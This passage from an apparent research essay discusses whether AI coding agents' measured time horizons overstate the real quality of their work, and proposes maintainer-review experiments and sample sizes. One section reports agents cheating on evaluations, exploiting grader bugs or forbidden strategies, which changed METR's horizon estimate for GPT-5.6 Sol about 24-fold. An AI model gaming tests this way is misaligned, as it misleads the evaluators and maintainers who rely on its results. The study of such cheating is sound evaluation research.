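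There is less evidence about the other projects. Greenblatt chose not to reveal what his two programs were, so outsiders can't test or review them. By his own account, one matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects but had bugs and missing features, and the other was mostly worse than the best open-source alternative. In *MirrorCode*, Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests from the agent and requires every test to pass, so the score is a strict measure of behaviour. The best versions of gotree failed one of 2,001 tests, on a rarely used command, and Epoch AI describes them as near-perfect. But the score doesn't measure whether anyone could maintain the code, and the task ends when the output matches, so the agents never have to add a feature afterwards.

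### Faults that the tests don't measure

Strong tests keep visible errors from accumulating, so they lengthen $H$, but they have no direct effect on faults that nobody tests for. In the accumulating-defects model, the real horizon can't exceed $D$. If the measured horizon grew faster than exponentially on easy-to-verify tasks and nothing else improved, the ratio of the measured horizon to the real one would therefore grow very quickly. With $D$ at 100 hours, raising $H$ from 100 to 1,000 hours would raise the ratio from 2 to 11.

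Better checks can also lengthen $D$, as the compiler's history shows. Regehr's random programs exposed hidden errors, which an agent could then repair. The agents that wrote Bun's parser fixes had similar help. Whether a fault is hidden depends on the tests used, so the gap on long projects depends partly on how much effort people put into checking.

Design quality is harder to test. Carlini assigned one agent to merge duplicate code, another to criticise the design and a third to write documentation. He judged the resulting code reasonable but nowhere near what an expert Rust programmer would produce. Greenblatt's agents wrote low-quality code and needed reminders to clean it up, although his instructions already asked for that. He later developed methods that he thought would make most of the code acceptable but leave some parts very poor. These experiences fit the decline in quality that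 *SlopCodeBench* found when agents repeatedly extended their own programs, but neither Carlini nor Greenblatt measured quality over time.

Even a quality that is easy to measure can lag behind. Carlini had one agent work on making the compiler's output efficient, but with every optimisation on, the compiler still produced less efficient code than GCC does with optimisation off. Speed wasn't a condition for passing the main test suites, and improving it takes more than finding and fixing individual errors.

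The Bun port is the best evidence that maintainers will accept very large changes written by agents. It amounts to about three person-years of work and now runs in a product with many users. But the maintainer who accepted it had also directed the agents, and his employer sells the model they used. None of these long projects went through a blinded review like METR's, which is a more demanding standard.

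### Cheating on the tests

Honest work looks better than it is when tests miss its defects. An agent can also lengthen its measured horizon by passing a test without doing the intended work. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task forbids, and normally counts it as failure.

With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the treatment of cheating decided the result. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported three estimates from the same data:

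| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It doubts that the model was far ahead of its rivals, because the model's other benchmark scores didn't suggest a large lead. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

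None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly. Discarding those attempts isn't fair either, because they aren't a random sample. Discarding them left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which means it had classified every attempt at those tasks as cheating.

This suggests that cheating was common on at least some long tasks, but METR didn't publish rates by task length. Cheating may well be more common on longer tasks, because a longer attempt offers more opportunities to cheat and an agent that can't find an honest solution has more to gain. But length may not be the cause. Long tasks also tend to be harder, and METR thinks the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat.

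Cheating can distort results most on long tasks, even if an agent's tendency to cheat doesn't depend on task length. Suppose an agent successfully cheats on 40% of the attempts it would otherwise fail, and its honest success rate follows METR's curve with $\beta = 1$. Its honest horizon is the task length at which it would succeed half the time without cheating. On tasks a tenth as long as that horizon, it would otherwise fail 9% of the time, so it successfully cheats on fewer than 4% of all attempts. On tasks ten times as long as the horizon, it successfully cheats on 36% of all attempts. If graders count these attempts as successes, the measured horizon is five times the honest one. If the agent cheated on 48% of the attempts it would otherwise fail, the measured horizon would be about 25 times the honest one. At 50%, there would be no measured horizon, because the measured success rate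 would never fall to one half.

Undetected cheating would therefore raise $H/R$ even if the quality of honest work stayed the same. It would also lower the acceptance rate on long tasks, since maintainers would reject the cheated solutions, and a reviewer who recorded only "accept" or "reject" couldn't tell whether cheating or accumulating defects had caused the drop. The ratio would rise over time if newer models cheat more often, and it could fall without any improvement in the code if they cheat less or evaluators catch more of the cheating.

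The *MirrorCode* results are less exposed to this problem. Epoch AI scores each program in a separate environment, and when it told agents to cheat, none succeeded under the current setup. The compiler and Bun also passed checks that their agents hadn't prepared for. The compiler handled Regehr's random programs after repairs, and Bun worked in everyday use of Claude Code.

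## Experiments that could tell the two models apart

The constant-factor and accumulating-defects models make different predictions about whether the acceptance half-length $D$ grows as fast as the measured horizon $H$ from one AI agent to the next. Existing studies can't show which prediction is right because none combines maintainers' reviews with a wide range of task lengths and several generations of agents, but a few feasible experiments could.

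### Acceptance by length and capability

In the most direct experiment, maintainers review test-passing solutions from several agents, on tasks that take people from 15 minutes to several days. Let $x$ be the base-2 logarithm of a task's length in hours and $m$ that of the agent's measured horizon, so that each rises by one with every doubling. A logistic regression then estimates how the acceptance rate $q$ depends on both:

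$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=a_0+a_1x+a_2m+a_3xm$$

The left side, the log-odds of acceptance, is 0 when $q$ is 50%, about 0.4 when $q$ is 60% and about −0.4 when $q$ is 40%.

| Coefficient | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $a_0$ | Log-odds for a one-hour task by an agent with a one-hour horizon |
| $a_1$ | Change with each doubling of task length, for that agent |
| $a_2$ | Change with each doubling of the agent's horizon, on one-hour tasks |
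| $a_3$ | Change in the effect of length with each doubling of the horizon |

In the simplest constant-factor model, maintainers accept the same share of work regardless of task length or agent, so every coefficient except $a_0$ is zero. More generally, whether $H/R$ stays constant depends on $a_1+a_2$. For a task as long as the agent's own horizon, $x$ equals $m$, so if $a_3$ is zero, the log-odds are $a_0+(a_1+a_2)m$. If the sum $a_1+a_2$ is zero, maintainers accept the same share of horizon-length work from every agent, and $H/R$ stays constant. If the sum is negative, $H/R$ rises as $H$ grows. For example, with $a_1$ at −0.4 and $a_2$ at 0.2, newer agents do better at every length, but $D$ doubles only once for every two doublings of $H$.

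The interaction $a_3$ is positive if newer agents lose less acceptance with each doubling of length. It is only part of the test, because in the last example $D$ falls behind even though $a_3$ is zero. If $a_3$ isn't zero, researchers have to compare the fitted acceptance rates at each agent's actual horizon.

Maintainers also need to review human solutions at every task length, and these should be first submissions, like the agents'. METR's human patches can't serve as a baseline for long tasks, because they changed only about 17 lines on average. If the log-odds of accepting human work change by $h_1$ with each doubling of task length, then $a_1-h_1$ replaces $a_1$ in the sum.

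When METR checked whether the order of reviews mattered, it gave each issue its own constant in the regression. This controls for differences in difficulty between issues, but the regression then can't estimate $a_1$, because each issue has only one length. It can still estimate $a_2$ and $a_3$, because several agents attempt each issue.

### How many reviews it takes

Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\Delta$ with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of solutions they need in each group is about

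$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\sum q_i(1-q_i)}{\Delta^2}$$

where the sum runs over all the groups in the comparison.

| Comparison | Acceptance rates | Reviews per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and long tasks, one agent | 60% and 40% | 95 | 190 |
| Change in that fall between two agents | 60% and 40%; 60% and 60% | 190 | 750 |
| Two agents, each at its own horizon | 50% and 14% | 23 | 46 |

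Detecting a 10-point change in the fall instead of a 20-point one would take four times as many reviews, or about 3,000. The last row uses the earlier example in which $D$ doubles half as fast as $H$ for a year. If reviewers also reject a third of good work, as METR's did, the rates become 34% and 10% and the number rises to about 40 per group. This comparison needs by far the fewest reviews, but it changes the tasks along with the agent, so it needs human solutions at both lengths to rule out the possibility that reviewers are stricter with eight-hour changes.

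These numbers assume independent verdicts, but some issues are harder to solve acceptably than others. If verdicts on solutions to the same issue have a correlation of 0.3 and maintainers review four solutions per issue, the comparison of short and long tasks needs about 180 reviews per group instead of 95. Comparing two agents on the same issues reduces the 750 reviews to about 530 because the issue's difficulty cancels out, provided that both agents pass the tests on every issue used.

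Long tasks also require many more attempts than reviews. On METR's curve with $\beta$ equal to 1, an agent passes the tests on 20% of tasks four times as long as its horizon, so it takes about 950 attempts to get 190 passing solutions to review.

### New work on old code

A maintainer's verdict doesn't show whether a fault would have caused trouble later, and records from real projects are hard to interpret. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that developers modified agent-written files less often than human-written ones. That could be because the code was stable, because few people used it, or because it was hard to understand.

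A continuation experiment avoids this ambiguity. It starts with two versions of a program, one written by an agent and one by people, that pass the same tests. Agents or developers who have seen neither version each add the same new feature to one of them, and the researchers compare success rates and times between the versions. In a third arm, an agent first cleans up the agent-written version, and the clean-up counts towards the total time. The programs should take people about as long to write as the agent's measured time horizon, and the experiment should include agents from at least two generations.

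If the constant-factor model is right, building on the agent's code takes the same percentage of extra time whichever generation of agent wrote it, and cleaning it up takes the same percentage of the original work. If defects accumulate faster than agents learn to avoid them, both percentages are higher for the newer agent's longer program. A cleaned-up version that works as well as the human one would show that the damage can be undone with a known amount of work.

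In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran the first two arms on short tasks. They took 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, deleted the bodies of the relevant functions and had an agent rewrite them. They kept the agent's version only if it passed all tests of existing behaviour and hadn't already solved the benchmark's issue. The same AI model then attempted that issue on both the agent's version and the developers' original. Success rates were lower on agent-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. When only one of the two attempts succeeded, it was the one on the developers' code 64% of the time.

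Complexity did not predict which version would do better. The clearest sign was a change in how the inherited code checked inputs or handled errors. With such a change, the odds that only the developers' version would succeed were 1.8 times as high. The date library's empty value for 31 April is a fault of this kind.

Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found little disadvantage once the inherited code passed its earlier tests. The drop Patel and colleagues measured averages about 5.5 points across task types, which is larger than any drop within Pan and colleagues' confidence interval. Differences in how much behaviour the old tests cover could explain this. Training data could too, because a model that has seen the developers' code and their later fix will build on the developers' version more easily, however good the agent's version is.

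Both studies also took the new requirement from the project's history, so it suits the developers' design. Pan and colleagues found that agents were more likely to succeed only on their own code when their earlier change had touched functions that the developers modified next. A fairer experiment would have someone write the new requirement without looking at either version of the code.

Other parts of these studies are worth copying. Pan and colleagues ran both arms on the first change of each sequence, where the starting code was identical, to see how much the results would differ by chance. The difference was 1.8 points, in favour of the agents' own history. On later changes, the disadvantage of that history grew from 4.0 points after one inherited change to 7.2 after two. Experiments with longer histories could look for the same pattern, but only in code that still passes its tests, since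 inherited test failures account for most of it here.

The clean-up arm can use Trivedi and Schmitt's method for checking that two versions of a program are equivalent. Their reference solution to each new task had to pass the hidden tests on both versions, and the unmodified program had to fail them. They also included six tasks in code that was the same in both versions, where any difference in results had to come from chance. *From Cosmetic to Structural* compares two kinds of instruction for the cleaning agent on 24,620 files. One leaves the clean-up to the agent's judgement, and the other has it work with a code-quality tool. The clean-up arm should use the second kind, because agents left to themselves mostly rename things.

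The experiment is expensive to run with developers instead of agents. *Echoes of AI* (2025) describes a preregistered version that began by having developers extend a Java web application with or without an AI assistant, though the study largely predates coding agents. Detecting a drop in success from 50% to 45% would take about 1,560 attempts per arm, which is feasible only with agents. Completion time is a better measure for people. In METR's data, 80% of individual working times are within a factor of about three of a task's estimated true length. With that much noise, detecting a doubling in completion time takes about 20 developers per arm, and detecting a 25% increase takes about 190.

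### One long task or reviewed pieces

Another design uses the same project in both arms. In the first, an agent builds a 16-hour project in one go, and a maintainer reviews the result. In the second, the same agent receives the same full specification but submits the project as eight two-hour pieces. The maintainer reviews each piece and has it corrected before the next one begins.

If acceptance doesn't depend on length and $q$ is 70%, the maintainer accepts 70% of the pieces at first submission and 70% of the whole projects. If acceptance halves with every 16 hours of work, the maintainer accepts 92% of the pieces but 50% of the whole projects. Detecting a difference that large takes about 15 verdicts on pieces and 15 on whole projects, before allowing for reviewers' noise. Researchers should then repeat the experiment with a later agent whose horizon is, say, four times as long, using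 a 64-hour project split into eight-hour pieces. The two percentages will stay the same if $D$ has kept pace with $H$, and both will fall if it hasn't.

An extra arm could have the agent submit pieces that nobody reviews until the end. If the eighth piece is worse there than in the reviewed arm, early defects are causing later ones. If it is equally good, defects are adding up but not causing new ones, and little is lost by reviewing only once, at the end.

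### Time to an acceptable result

Longer tasks are more likely to fail a yes-or-no review, because one serious fault anywhere can get the whole change rejected. Suppose an agent leaves one such fault in every ten hours of work, at random, and each takes an hour to repair. About 90% of one-hour tasks would have no fault, but only 2% of 40-hour tasks would. Repairs would still take 10% of the original time on average at both lengths. The same work would therefore support the accumulating-defects model if measured by acceptance, but a constant factor if measured by repair time.

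Researchers should therefore also measure how long it takes to make each solution acceptable. METR suggested studying the time needed to reach a finished patch, and its reviewers already recorded how long they spent on each patch and how long they would need to write a proper one from scratch. In the new experiment, someone would repair each solution, and a second maintainer would decide when the repair is finished. If repairing a solution takes longer than starting again, the time from scratch would count instead.

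Under the constant-factor model, repairs take the same share of the from-scratch time at each agent's own horizon, while under the accumulating-defects model that share rises from one generation of agents to the next. Detecting a doubling of the share would take about 20 timed repairs per group if repair times are as noisy as METR's working times, or about 35 reviewers' estimates per group if those are as noisy as METR's estimates of task length. Repair time therefore needs a smaller sample than acceptance, and it is closer to the burden that using an agent would put on a project.

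### What could imitate an effect of length

Longer tasks are often harder in other ways. A week-long project may require an unusual algorithm that no half-hour task needs, and maintainers may reject the solution because of that algorithm. Splitting one project into pieces avoids much of this problem. For separate tasks, Patel and colleagues measured difficulty by the other AI models' success rate on the same task, but that rate also partly reflects length.

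Errors in task length cause the opposite problem. METR found that 80% of its length estimates were within about fourfold of the true value. If true lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 15 minutes to 32 hours, errors of that size shrink the estimated $a_1$ by about a third but leave $a_2$ roughly unchanged. This makes $a_1+a_2$ look less negative than it is, which favours the constant-factor model. METR has tried to correct its horizons for such errors by adding more random error, measuring the effect and extrapolating back to zero error. The same method could correct $a_1$, though the corrected value would be quite uncertain.

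Studying only the solutions that pass creates a selection effect. Suppose maintainers accept 70% of every agent's passing solutions to easy tasks and 40% of those to hard tasks. An old agent that passes only easy tasks has an acceptance rate of 70%. A new agent that passes equal numbers of easy and hard tasks has a rate of 55%, although it is more capable and its code is no worse. Comparing two agents only on tasks that both pass removes this distortion but can leave very few tasks. On one of Patel and colleagues' benchmarks, it left 16 of 124 tasks.

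The real horizon doesn't have this problem, because it depends on the share of all attempts that end in acceptable work. Researchers can estimate it directly by counting attempts that fail the tests as rejections. They need $q$ to find out why the real horizon falls behind the measured one.

Reviewers may also recognise code written by AI, and a long change gives them more clues than a short one. Suppose that recognising an agent's work lowers acceptance from 60% to 45%, and that reviewers recognise it in 20% of short changes and 80% of long ones. Acceptance would then fall from 57% for short changes to 48% for long ones, even if their quality were the same. To account for this, researchers could ask reviewers to guess who wrote each solution and include the guesses in the analysis. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) showed reviewers the same pieces of code with or without a label saying that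 a language model had written them. Adding such labels at random to short and long changes would show whether the bias grows with length.

### AI reviewers

Language models could review thousands of solutions cheaply, but their errors may depend on length. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) used F1 scores to measure how well AI reviewers find known bugs. A reviewer gets a high F1 score only if it finds most of the bugs and raises few false alarms. The best reviewer scored 0.657 on changes under 10 lines and 0.043 on changes over 150 lines. However, the changes differed in more than size, because the small ones mostly contained artificial bugs, while the large ones came from real projects, and a program had extracted the list of real bugs.

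An AI reviewer that misses more faults in long changes than in short ones would hide a decline in acceptance. For example, maintainers might accept 60% of short solutions and 40% of long ones. A reviewer that approves all of these, but also approves 10% of the unacceptable short solutions and half of the unacceptable long ones, would approve 64% of short solutions and 70% of long ones, so acceptance would seem to rise with length.

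Giving the AI reviewer more information or fuller instructions doesn't reliably help. In Kumar (2026), *SWE-PRBench*, eight leading models found only 15% to 31% of the problems human reviewers had raised, and adding context made them worse. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested prompts that also asked for an explanation. On one benchmark, these prompts cut the number of faulty programs GPT-4o accepted from 19 to none, but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451.

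Researchers therefore need to compare an AI reviewer with human decisions before relying on it. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) did this with human-labelled solutions and used a reviewer from a different company than the tested models, since a model may favour its own family's work. *MathlibPR* (2026) tests AI reviewers against real merge decisions in a library of formal mathematics and counts "uncertain" as a wrong answer, so a reviewer can't improve its score by avoiding difficult cases. For FrontierCode, Lu and colleagues had each task's author write four solutions of different quality to check that the grading criteria separated them. For a study of task length, maintainers would need to prepare such sets for both short and long tasks.

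Calibration can improve agreement considerably. In *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026), a language model at Meta repeatedly rewrote an AI reviewer's instructions to bring its verdicts closer to known outcomes. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with hidden tests rose from 0.36 to 0.60 when the reviewer could also see the developers' own solution. Agreement with engineers' decisions to merge or abandon an agent's changes rose from 0.16 to 0.51, though on only 17 changes. In a larger set that included those 17, the calibrated reviewer still approved 11 of the 23 changes that engineers had abandoned.

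On 16 changes from an older version of the agent's workflow, the recalibrated reviewer's agreement was about zero, compared with 0.50 for the reviewer it replaced. This is a problem for a study of successive agents, because the standard may shift if researchers recalibrate the reviewer for every generation, but its errors may change between generations if they don't. Maintainers would have to review a random sample from every combination of agent and task length, so that researchers could correct the AI reviewer's verdicts on the rest.

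Adding AI reviews would currently save only a modest amount of human work. If an AI reviewer's verdicts correlate at 0.5 with maintainers', even unlimited AI reviews would reduce the human reviews needed by about a quarter, from 750 to 560. Human reviewers can also miss failures that tests catch. Shahidi and colleagues had two teams of engineers spend about five minutes on each of 56 changes, 36 of which failed hidden tests. One team missed 33 of those failures and the other missed 32. Maintainers' reviews can therefore supplement good tests but not replace them, particularly if the time allowed doesn't grow with the size of the change.

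### What longer tasks cost

The experiments need tasks much longer than most of those people have been timed on. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* calls for tasks of 16 hours to five days and asks why METR hasn't just paid for more. One commenter replies that METR's incomplete set of human times already took several researcher-years. The commenter expects costs to grow exponentially with task length and the tasks to become less realistic, because most work that takes a person 16 hours or more isn't self-contained. A METR employee adds that money isn't the only obstacle, and that models seem to have partly solved *MirrorCode* before it was finished.

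Suppose a 16-hour task takes 40 hours to prepare, about as long as a FrontierCode task takes, and one person then works through it to time it. If each of two agents supplies two passing solutions per task, the 750-review experiment needs 95 long tasks, or about 5,300 hours of work (more than two and a half person-years) before any reviews. Comparing each agent at its own horizon, with 40 reviews per group, needs about 20 long tasks and 1,100 hours.

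Researchers could save some of this by reusing existing material. For example, maintainers could review agents' passing solutions to the day-long milestones in *SWE-Milestone*. The reply to the forum post also suggests calibrating AI judges to estimate task lengths, which would avoid the human timing but add noise to $a_1$. Evaluators could also save every solution that today's agents produce, so that maintainers can later review them together with those of newer agents, in random order and by a single standard.
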